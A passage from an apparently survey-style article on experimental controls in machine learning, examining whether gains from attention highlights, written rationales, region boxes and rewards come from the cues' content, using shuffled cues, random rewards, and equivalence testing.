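| Attention across all layers forced to match | 63.2 | 81.3 | 89.56 | 92.40 |

The ordinary penalty more than doubles the agreement for last-layer attention but barely changes it for DecompX. The model apparently satisfies the penalty in its last layer, while earlier layers still combine the words much as before. The 2.1-point gain on long film reviews therefore comes with little evidence that the model relies more on the highlighted words.

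It is also far smaller than the 6.3 points that Joshi and colleagues found with three runs. The baseline's scores on this dataset vary a lot from run to run, and Ferreira and colleagues note that the average improves partly because fewer runs turn out badly. Regularisation could easily reduce the number of bad runs, even if the highlights were meaningless.

In the last row, Ferreira and colleagues required the model to match the highlights closely across all layers. The model then relied on the highlighted words by every measure, but its scores fell below the baseline on all the new datasets. The results therefore include both a gain without reliance and reliance without a gain, which is good evidence against the usual explanation of the gain. They are weaker evidence that the highlights have no value, because such a strict constraint could hurt a model even with ideal cues. Forcing the model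 to match random words just as closely would show how much of the loss the constraint itself causes.

Agreement with people needs its own control. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, trained older recurrent networks on three text datasets and penalised the entropy of their attention, without using human highlights. The attention maps moved closer to human highlights on all three. On sentence pairs, a strong penalty lowered the classification score from 0.815 to about 0.793, and training on the human highlights also lowered it. Closer agreement with highlights can come from concentrating attention, much as random cues raised HINT's agreement with human maps.

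### Gains that depend on the model

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) made the widest comparison, in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They turned six datasets, covering arguments, sentiment, hate speech, sentence pairs, grammatical phrases and names, into 14 tasks. On each task they fine-tuned four small language models with and without attention regularisation, three times each.

| Model | Tasks with a higher average score | Of these, consistent across runs |
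|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

The average score rose in 27 of 56 cases, about what one would expect if the highlights had no effect. A gain counts as "consistent" when the whole 95% interval lies above the baseline, though intervals based on three runs are rough. By the same standard, six cases show a consistent loss.

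A few of the gains are large. BERT's score for recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics rose by 14%, from 0.692 to about 0.79, nearly closing the gap to its score on familiar topics. But the other three models' scores fell by 3% to 7% on the same task with the same highlights. The largest gain, 22%, came from ModernBERT on hate speech, where its baseline was only 0.499. BERT started from 0.660 on that task and gained 1%. A gain that appears mainly where ordinary training went badly may come as much from steadier training as from the highlighted words.

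Kamp and colleagues also tested whether the gain was related to the quality of the highlights. They measured how much a model's confidence in the right label changes when it sees only the highlighted words. If the content of the highlights drives the gain, datasets whose highlights are enough on their own to predict the label should benefit most. For BERT, the correlation was in the expected negative direction (−0.49) but far from significant, with only six data points. The other models showed little or no relationship.

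Another of their results shows why a control would help. In the hate-speech data, several people highlighted words in each post. Marking every word that anyone had chosen raised Pythia's score by 7% and ModernBERT's by 22%, while marking only the words that everyone had chosen raised them by 3% and 14%. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the disputed words are useful. But including those words also increases the number marked, and they report no model trained with an equal number of random words marked. Throughout the study, they compare regularised models only with models that had no highlights, so the gains remain unexplained.

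### Explanations in a prompt

Explanations can also go into a language model's prompt. Kamp and colleagues cite two studies in which prompt explanations built from measures of word importance improved models such as Mistral-7B. Regularisation can't be the cause, because there is no training. But the improvement might come from having a longer prompt, or from repeating some of the input's words, regardless of which ones. Scrambling an explanation keeps its length and vocabulary, so it tests whether the wording matters. An explanation taken from another example is still fluent but concerns the wrong input, so it serves as a shuffled cue.

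## Do written reasoning, region boxes and rewards in large models pass similar tests?

Many vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 learn from examples that include written reasoning, and some also learn to mark boxes or crops of the image before answering. These additions serve as cues, much like attention maps and highlighted words. The closest tests of their content used text-only models trained on wrong or swapped reasoning. Reinforcement learning has its own control, which assigns rewards by coin flip instead of for right answers.

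### Written rationales for medical images

In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) trained models called MedChain-R1 to find things in sequences of medical images. Typically, the model is given two scans and answers with a box showing what has changed. The score is the average overlap between the model's box and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

The cues are about 150,000 written rationales that explain why the boxed region answers the question. A large vision-language model wrote them with the correct box in view, so they justify a known answer rather than record a search for it. The main comparison trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, one to write a rationale and then the box, and the other to give only the box. Rationales raised the score from 71.39 to 74.96, a total gain of 3.56 points (95% interval 3.13 to 4.00).

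That interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test questions. Dukre and colleagues trained each version once, and the two runs also differed in batch size and in the rule for choosing which checkpoint to keep, so they don't present the gain as a causal estimate.

They then gave the model trained with rationales two more tests. In one, it had to answer without writing a rationale first. In the other, they inserted a rationale from a different task before it answered.

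| Task | Trained on boxes only | Trained with rationales | Same model, no rationale at test | Same model, wrong rationale at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes between aligned scans | 66.76 | 82.86 | 82.15 | 65.19 |
| Changes between unaligned scans | 66.64 | 81.30 | 80.94 | 80.16 |
| Object tracking | 58.27 | 64.77 | 55.26 | 46.74 |
| Matching between views | 56.21 | 54.01 | 49.72 | 39.55 |
| Finding a described region | 72.85 | 69.67 | 66.36 | 56.88 |
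| All eight tasks | 71.39 | 74.96 | 72.02 | 62.77 |

The two tasks about changes between scans account for roughly 90% of the total gain, if each has about 1,000 questions, as the published percentages imply. But the baseline looks weak on these tasks. MedSeq-Grounder, an earlier model that also trained on boxes only, scores 83.29 and 83.72 on them, higher than the model with rationales. It started from a different base model and trained on more examples, so the comparison is only rough. Still, it shows that a model can do this well without rationales, and that better training on boxes alone might have closed much of the gap.

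### Swapping rationales at test time and in training

The wrong rationale lowers the score by 12.2 points, so the trained model clearly uses the text that comes before its answer. Most of this drop is probably harm from misleading text about a different task, because removing the rationale lowers the score by only 2.9 points. Dukre and colleagues add that the mismatched text is unlike anything the model was trained on.

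Because the swap happens after training, it tests whether the model uses its rationale but can't test whether training needed correct rationales. Testing that would require retraining the model with each example's correct box but a rationale from another example. Shuffling the rationales this way would preserve their length, medical vocabulary and format, and the amount of text the model has to predict. If the retrained model still scored about 75, the content of the rationales would have added nothing.

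The table shows that how much a model gains from training with rationales can differ from how much it depends on them at test time. On changes between unaligned scans, training with rationales added 14.7 points, yet the finished model hardly depends on them, losing only 1.1 points with a wrong rationale and 0.4 with none. On matching between views, training with rationales lowered the score by 2.2 points, yet the model depends on them heavily, and a wrong rationale at test time lowers the score by another 14.5.

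### Boxes, points and crops

*Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) isolates the effect of boxes more carefully. It compares three versions of Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model, trained on the same images, questions, answers and reasoning. The reasoning was plain text in one version, included boxes around the objects it mentioned in another, and included single points in the third. Any difference between the versions therefore comes from the boxes or points.

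Points did better than boxes on all four scores from two counting benchmarks, for example 39.03 against 37.24, although a box also gives an object's size. An extra reward for the grounding itself raised all four scores with boxes, by 0.05 to 1.57. With points, it raised two scores by less than 0.3 and lowered the other two by 0.69 and 1.71. The extra reward therefore had little consistent effect on counting. Writing down coordinates might help a model count just by making it list the objects one by one. A fourth version with boxes in random places would show whether the coordinates have to be correct.

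*CropVLM* (2025) describes a small model that chooses a crop for a larger model to process in more detail. It is trained by reinforcement learning, without human boxes, based on whether its crops help with the answer. The paper argues that objective rewards ensure the improvements are genuine. They may be genuine, but choosing the right place may not have caused them, because even a badly placed crop adds information by showing part of the image in more detail. Random crops of the same size would measure this generic effect. Centre crops would be a harder test, because they came close to human gaze in the video experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues.

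### Training on the wrong reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran the shuffled-cue test on written reasoning. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, each model writes a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. The log lists each cell the algorithm considers, the distance travelled to reach it and an estimate of the distance left to the goal. A program can check every line, which is hardly possible with reasoning in ordinary language.

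Training on correct logs gave much better results than training on the paths alone, so the total gain was real. Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each maze and its correct path with the log of a different maze. Models trained on these swapped logs did about as well as those trained on correct logs, and better on kinds of maze absent from the training data, so the content effect was close to zero on familiar mazes and negative on unfamiliar ones. One possible reason is that writing any log gives the network more computation before it outputs a path.

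Something similar seems to happen with question answering. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such intermediate text as thought, describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned on incorrect steps and correct answers outperformed models fine-tuned on correct steps.

Models that learn from correct reasoning can still reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which uses artificial school maths problems, the written derivation was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers on problems that took 15 operations, and for 31.6% on problems that took 23. So a test on easy problems could suggest a much closer link between reasoning and answers than a test on hard ones.

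### Correct rewards can make up for wrong reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tests wrong reasoning in the now-common two-stage training, where a model first learns to imitate worked solutions and reinforcement learning then rewards it for right answers. The tests used OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset.

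Misra and colleagues collected the model's typical mistakes, sorted them into six types and inserted them into correct solutions. For example, one solution multiplies 12 by 3 and divides by 2 to get 18 students. The corrupted version multiplies by 2 instead of dividing and gets 72. A program carried each error through to the end of the solution. As a more extreme control, they replaced the solutions with a few toy sums, such as 26 + 760, that share only the solutions' layout, and made some of these sums wrong too.

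The table gives the percentage of test questions that the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

| Worked solutions in the first stage | After the first stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.00 |
| Correct solutions | 43.61 | 60.71 |
| Corrupted solutions only | 13.80 | about 60 |
| Eight correct toy sums | | 60.93 |
| Eight wrong toy sums | | 69.30 |

Corrupted solutions look much worse than correct ones after the first stage, but the difference almost disappears after reinforcement learning. Averaged over the kinds of error, the score was never more than 0.5 points from the score with correct solutions, and the worst single combination was 1.83 points below it. Correct solutions raised the score by 25.7 points over reinforcement learning alone, and corrupted ones raised it by nearly as much.

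The fall to 13.80 doesn't measure the effect of bad reasoning alone, because in two thirds of the corrupted datasets the model was also trained on wrong final answers. The recovery needs a qualification too, because the second stage gave the model accurate information by rewarding correct answers on the full, uncorrupted dataset.

The toy sums suggest that the first stage mainly teaches the model how to lay out an answer. The model scored 8 points higher with eight wrong sums than with eight correct ones, but the sums' content can hardly explain this gap. More likely, results from so few examples vary a lot.

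### Random rewards

The second training stage can have a random control of its own. In the usual method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each question. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then computes an advantage for each answer,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

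In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with a coin flip for every answer. This corresponds to a variable random cue, since the rewards don't depend on the answers and are drawn anew each time. Every answer, right or wrong, therefore has an average advantage of zero. They also tried rewarding only a common wrong answer, rewarding any answer in the requested format, and rewarding the answer the untrained model gave most often.

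The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in maths, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4 before this training.

| Reward | Gain over the starting model | Content effect of correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | |
| Most frequent answer | 27.1 | 2.0 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 | 5.0 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 | 7.7 |
| Correct format | 13.8 | 15.3 |

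Rewards assigned by coin flip account for almost three quarters of the total gain. Correct rewards add another 7.7 points. That is probably more than chance, since the choice of the 500 questions could produce a gap of up to about 5 points. Rewards for wrong answers still carry some information. Shao and colleagues point out that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, and that the model earns a reward only if its answer is readable.

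Unlike Qwen2.5-Math, Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and OLMo models improved clearly only when the rewards were correct. Random rewards are assigned the same way for every model, so the explanation for Qwen2.5-Math's gains must involve something it already had before this training.

### Do random rewards strengthen an existing habit?

Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before reinforcement learning, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, this shift alone would raise the score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

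Reasoning in code can also raise the score without any training. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2. Code isn't the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500 when answers with code could earn no reward.

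Why would coin flips strengthen anything? Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of a word divided by its old one. For each word, training maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1 - \varepsilon,\ 1 + \varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. This stops a positive advantage from pushing a word's probability further up once it has risen by 20%, and a negative one from pushing it further down once it has fallen by 20%. Between these limits, random pushes cancel out on average. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones.

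For a word with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two corrections roughly balance. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the word can only receive the upward correction. Words the model already strongly favours therefore tend to become more probable. Random rewards would thus help by strengthening a habit, unlike the random cues on VQA-CP, which seemed to help by weakening one.

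When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though individual runs still rose or fell by chance. In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, they attribute the gains to clipping and say that such gains can occur without genuine improvements in capability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model and reached the opposite conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Their runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with clipping got worse. They found that clipping makes the model more confident in its most likely answers, but scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell with greater confidence. Since random-reward runs vary so much, a few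 runs with and without clipping may not settle the question.

### Had the model already seen the test questions?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included many of the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the model reproduced the remaining 40% word for word in 54.60% of cases, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it completed none of the questions exactly and answered only 2% correctly.

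If random rewards only help the model retrieve memorised answers, the gain should disappear on new problems. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions at random and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on 5-step problems, which faded on 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. The comparison is not entirely even, because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was a coin flip.

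They also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 comes from a low baseline. The standard chat format, which wraps each question in a fixed template, greatly lowers the untrained Qwen model's score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restores the score the model gets without the template.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found signs of memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the questions and answers together. The model was getting better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text around them. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. Yan and colleagues also identified neurons in Qwen whose strength they could adjust to raise or lower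 its score on memorised problems.

The model still improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which it had probably not seen. Correct, wrong and random rewards all improved its answers to the same questions, so the improvement more likely came from a better answer format than from the content of any reward.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues doubt that memorisation fully explains the gains from random rewards. These rewards also helped a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model's outputs. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 within 100 steps without clipping, before training broke down at around step 150, and it also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't gain in the same way, though it may have seen the same test questions. The Llama result doesn't rule out memorisation, because Chen and colleagues note that both its base model and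 its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500. The Qwen result is better evidence for their view, because it suggests that having seen the questions isn't enough to produce the gains.

They propose that the strength of the model decides. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right. Correct rewards would give these answers a certain total advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation), and random rewards take away, on average,

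$$E[\Delta] = \frac{n_c (G - n_c)}{G}$$

of it. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when half of the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. A strong model therefore has less to lose from random rewards. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 answers are right, so the average alone doesn't favour strong models. Chen and colleagues add that strong models lose more through right answers that go unrewarded than through wrong answers that earn a reward. This may explain why random rewards do them less harm, but not why a model should improve.

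In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this account by separating the answers from the model that learns from them. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of general pretraining and solved 2.5% of newly generated maths problems. The later one had also started mid-training, a stage with more selected and task-focused data, and solved 13.5%. Both then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each.

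The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average from its own answers and 2.9 from the later version's. The later version gained 4.5 from the earlier version's answers and 13.7 from its own. The quality of the answers mattered, as Chen and colleagues would expect. But the later version gained more from either set, so something about the learning model itself must matter too.

### Random words in place of the questions

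Mao and colleagues also replaced the maths problems with random words and word fragments, but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the final number on a marked line. The rewards were random too, so the training data contained neither a problem to solve nor any sign of which answers were good.

A mid-training version of OLMo-2-7B scored 20.5% on real test problems before this training and up to 68.5% after it. When the researchers also removed the instruction, leaving only random text, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. An instruction containing no mathematics was therefore enough to bring out an ability the model already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

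The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the right answers. Average gains are a fairer measure, and they are much less stable. At the start of mid-training, random rewards on ordinary maths questions raised the score by 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve mid-training versions, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

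These results weaken the case for memorisation as a general explanation, since the test problems were newly generated. They are still consistent with memorisation by Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, where the direct evidence for it is strong. Random rewards may make a model do more of what it already tends to do when asked for maths, which could be recalling an answer in one model and writing out the steps in the right format in another.

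### One control, different verdicts

The same random control leads to quite different conclusions depending on the starting model and the test.

| Starting model | Test | Effect of random rewards | Effect of correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | +21.4 | +29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | New 10-step arithmetic | no reliable gain | steady gain |
| OLMo-2-7B, finished base model | MATH-500 | little or no gain | clear gain |
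| OLMo-2-7B, early pretraining | New maths problems | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, end of pretraining | New maths problems | +4.3 | +79.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B, start of mid-training | New maths problems | +26.8 | clear gain |

At the end of pretraining, nearly all of OLMo-2's gain depends on correct rewards. Shortly afterwards, random rewards alone produce a large average gain with the same architecture and on the same test. An experiment run only early in pretraining would find no difference between correct and random rewards, because the model can't yet learn from either.

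Partly random rewards also give mixed results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty reward signals. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02 on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85 when all were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. Shao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Math by rewarding the word "python". But in an arithmetic study described in the survey, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing this word cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

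This matters for new training methods because many researchers test them mainly on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both improved Qwen models as much as correct rewards did, but with few exceptions they didn't improve the other models.

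## How should a controlled comparison be run and read?

The first step is to write down why the cues should help, because that reason determines which control could refute it. For example, shuffled cues can test the claim that cues help because they reflect human judgement of each picture.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) matched each control to a rival explanation in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*. They took a language model with extra training in coding and recorded which of two ordinary words it chose in 5,664 prompts unrelated to code. A second model, trained only on these choices, solved 51.2% of the problems in a coding test. They claim that the information lies in which word goes with which prompt. But any fine-tuning on such prompts might help, so they trained one control on the choices of the original model, which had not had the extra coding training.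 It scored 46.7%. The coding-trained model might also favour certain words regardless of the prompt, so they trained another control on the same words paired with the wrong prompts. It scored 45.9%, 5.3 points below the model trained on the true pairs (95% interval 1.2 to 9.6).

### Matching the training

All conditions, including the baseline, should train on the same questions, from the same starting models and for the same number of updates. If a method adds a second stage, as HINT does, the baseline should go through that stage too, with the cue loss switched off. Otherwise the generic effect includes the benefit of training for longer.

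Conditions with the same settings can still receive different amounts of training. If each condition stops when its validation score stops improving, some will train longer than others, so researchers should report how many updates each one actually received. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison in which three automated machine-learning systems had the same nominal time budget, but only two enforced it as a hard limit.

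A single shuffle may also happen to give many pictures a map that fits, so it is safer to draw a new one for each training run. Zhang and colleagues went further and rebuilt their experiment five times, each time with new prompts, a new coding model and a new control, and did three training runs for each version. The true pairs scored higher in all 15 comparisons, by 4.8 points on average.

### Tuning for the real cues only

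Researchers usually tune the cue-loss weight, learning rate and other settings using real cues, then run the control with the same settings, which favours the real cues. In the following hypothetical experiment, the baseline scores 60.0 and the researchers try three cue-loss weights.

| Weight of the cue loss | Real cues | Shuffled cues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.8 | 62.6 | −0.8 |
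| 1 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 2.2 |

Tuning the penalty weight for real cues only would give a weight of 1 and a content effect of 1.3 points. Tuning it separately for each condition would reduce the effect to 0.4 points. A control may well need a lower weight, because following a wrong cue closely does more harm than following it loosely.

In general, let $f_c(h)$ be the average score of condition $c$ with settings $h$, and let $h_{real}$ and $h_{ctrl}$ be the best settings for the real cues and for the control. Then

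$$f_{real}(h_{real}) - f_{ctrl}(h_{real}) = \underbrace{f_{real}(h_{real}) - f_{ctrl}(h_{ctrl})}_{\text{effect with equal tuning}} + \underbrace{f_{ctrl}(h_{ctrl}) - f_{ctrl}(h_{real})}_{\text{bias}}$$

The bias can't be negative, because no settings suit the control better than $h_{ctrl}$. If the control ties with the real cues despite this disadvantage, that is strong evidence that the content of the cues doesn't explain the gain. A win for the real cues is weaker evidence that it does.

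The comparison at shared settings is still worth reporting because it changes only the content. But it should appear next to one where each condition has its own best settings. Including a weight of zero in the search for those settings keeps a harmful control from inflating the content effect.

Unequal tuning also gives one condition more chances to score well by luck. Suppose five settings are equally good, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the researchers try each setting once. The best of the five scores will be about 0.47 points too high on average. If only the real cues get five tries, luck alone will produce an apparent content effect of almost half a point. Both conditions therefore need the same number of tries, and the final scores should come from new runs of the chosen settings.

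Other areas of machine learning show how large the bias can be. LoRA, a method for fine-tuning large models with less computing power, has many proposed variants. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), one variant scored 64.06 on maths problems at a low learning rate, 11 points above ordinary LoRA. But when each method was used at its best learning rate, ordinary LoRA outscored most of the variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods and likewise attributes a false sense of progress to badly chosen learning rates. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested training algorithms reported to make language models learn 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Against a well-tuned baseline, the speedup was only 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

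Extra training runs don't solve this problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the cases it examined.

### Decisions to make before training

Before seeing any test scores, researchers should choose the main comparison and set one rule for picking the final checkpoint in every condition. With three sets of questions (training, in-distribution and out-of-distribution) and four scores for each (yes/no, number, other and overall), there are 12 ways to compare real cues with a control. If these comparisons were independent and the cues' content had no effect, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 46%.

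All 12 scores are still worth reporting. Training accuracy indicates how strongly each condition limits the model's fit to the training data. In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores should come from the same trained model, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends. Scores by question type can reveal effects that cancel out in the total, as happened with SCR.

The comparison should also report a measure of grounding, with the same controls as for accuracy, and preferably one that differs from what the cue loss trains. Shrestha and colleagues suggest using artificial datasets that record the relevant objects for every question, or tasks in which the answer is a set of boxes.

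İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, preregistered a decision rule for experiments with small code-writing models. A model trained on information about its errors had to beat first the untreated model and then a placebo model trained on error information from the wrong tasks. The model with real error information and the untreated model each passed the public tests on 8 tasks, and the placebo model passed on 10. The real information therefore failed the first step, so there was no gain to explain. İşcan adds that the tie with the untreated model is not evidence of equivalence.

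### Variation between runs and between questions

Scores vary with the random seed used in training and with the sample of test questions. A larger test set reduces only the variation from the questions. The variation from seeds averages out only over more training runs. Several checkpoints from one run don't count as several runs, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of a single run.

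A confidence interval that leaves out variation between runs can be far too narrow. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) simulated comparisons in which the runs differed a lot and computed 95% intervals from the test items alone. Only about 53% of these intervals contained the true difference, and extra runs didn't help. The 2020 tests on HINT and SCR also accounted for only variation between questions.

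Many runs on one test set have the opposite limitation, because they establish a result only for those questions. If two models disagree on 10% of 10,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a sampling error of about 0.3 points. To draw conclusions about similar questions, researchers can resample runs and questions together, as Ying and colleagues did, but this needs more than a couple of runs. In one of Knopov and Shvai's simulations, 95% intervals computed this way from two runs per method contained the true difference only 84% of the time.

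Variation between runs depends heavily on the task, so an estimate from another dataset is a poor guide. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a standard deviation over five seeds of about 0.3 points on one language task and 4.3 on another. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) obtained an estimate of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

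### Testing for equivalence

To show that the content of the cues doesn't matter, researchers first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest content effect that would make no practical difference. After training, they compute a 90% confidence interval for the content effect. With $n$ runs per condition, a standard deviation $s$ between runs and a measured effect $\hat{\Delta}$, the interval is

$$\hat{\Delta} \pm t\, s \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

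where $t$ comes from a standard table and is 1.86 for five runs per condition. If the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the two conditions are equivalent for practical purposes. The level is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether real cues could be better by $\delta$ or more, and the other whether they could be worse by that much.

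The margin should be based on a practical decision. Knopov and Shvai compared a training method with a more complicated one and set the margin at the smallest improvement that would have justified the added complexity. For cues, the margin could be the smallest gain that would justify the cost of collecting human annotations.

Researchers sometimes do this in reverse and report the smallest margin their data would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this margin an exclusion bound, because it rules out larger effects but doesn't show that smaller ones are negligible. The half-point limit on HINT's content effect, which came from the size of the VQA-CP test set, is an exclusion bound.

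An interval that includes zero but extends beyond the margin shows neither a difference nor equivalence. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), which compares ways of correcting a robot's mistakes, reports such results as "no difference detected" and never as equivalence.

### A worked example

Suppose the baseline scores 60.0, real cues 63.0 and shuffled cues 62.6, with each condition at its best settings and a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. The total gain is 3.0 points, of which 2.6 is the generic effect and 0.4 is the content effect. The researchers decided beforehand that a content effect below 0.5 points wouldn't be worth the cost of the annotations.

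With five runs per condition, the 90% interval for the content effect is 0.4 ± 0.47, or −0.07 to 0.87. The true effect could be zero or well above the margin, so the experiment can't establish whether the content has an effect or whether that effect is within the margin. It does show that the content explains less than a third of the gain, so we can reject the claim that the cues' content produced most of it.

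The experiment had little chance of showing equivalence in the first place. Even if the two kinds of cue worked equally well, five runs per condition would have shown it less than one time in five. For an 80% chance, Knopov and Shvai give a formula that works out at roughly

$$n \approx 17\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per condition, so halving the margin quadruples the cost. The example needs 11 runs, or 12 after a correction for small samples.

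But the standard deviation of 0.4 is an estimate from a few runs. When Knopov and Shvai planned experiments using the standard deviation from pilots of five runs per condition, the planned 80% chance was actually 60% to 66%. Using the upper end of a confidence range for the variance instead raised it to between 78% and 80%. In the example, this more cautious method gives a standard deviation of 0.53, and the corrected formula then gives 20 new runs per condition.

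If those 20 runs give the same averages and standard deviation, the interval narrows to between 0.19 and 0.61. The whole interval is above zero, so the cues' content does help a little. But it still extends past the 0.5 margin, so the researchers can't call the effect negligible. If the true effect is 0.4, they would need about 200 runs per condition for an 80% chance of showing that it lies within the margin.

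With a margin of 1 point, the first five runs would have shown equivalence. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the interval can therefore get almost any verdict they like.

Averages can also hide failed runs. If one run in twenty collapses, five runs will usually include no collapse, and a condition that sometimes fails badly may look equivalent to one that never does. Knopov and Shvai recommend looking at the score of every run before testing the averages.

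### What different patterns support

In the table below, a tie means that the interval lies inside the margin.

| Result | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Real cues and all controls tie, above the baseline | The gain on this test doesn't depend on the cues' content | Scores by question type, and the accuracy of the cues |
| Real cues beat the baseline and all controls, which stay near the baseline | The content causes most of the gain | Other datasets and models |
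| Real cues beat the baseline, but controls fall below it | Real cues help and wrong cues do harm | A separately tuned control, or one that disrupts training less |
| Irrelevant cues tie with real ones, but random cues fail | Separating the regions consistently matters more than which side the cue favours | Whether random cues fail because they are inconsistent or because they do harm |
| Shuffled cues tie with real ones, but random cues fail | General features of human cues are enough | A cue that marks only the centre |
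| Accuracy ties, but grounding is better with real cues | The content changes what the model relies on, but this test doesn't reward it | A test that is hard to pass without grounding |

Irrelevant cues can match human cues even when random cues do not. For example, SCR's training accuracy on VQA-CP was about 6 points lower with fixed random cues than with either human or irrelevant ones. A consistent separation of the regions may be easier for the model to satisfy than a random list.

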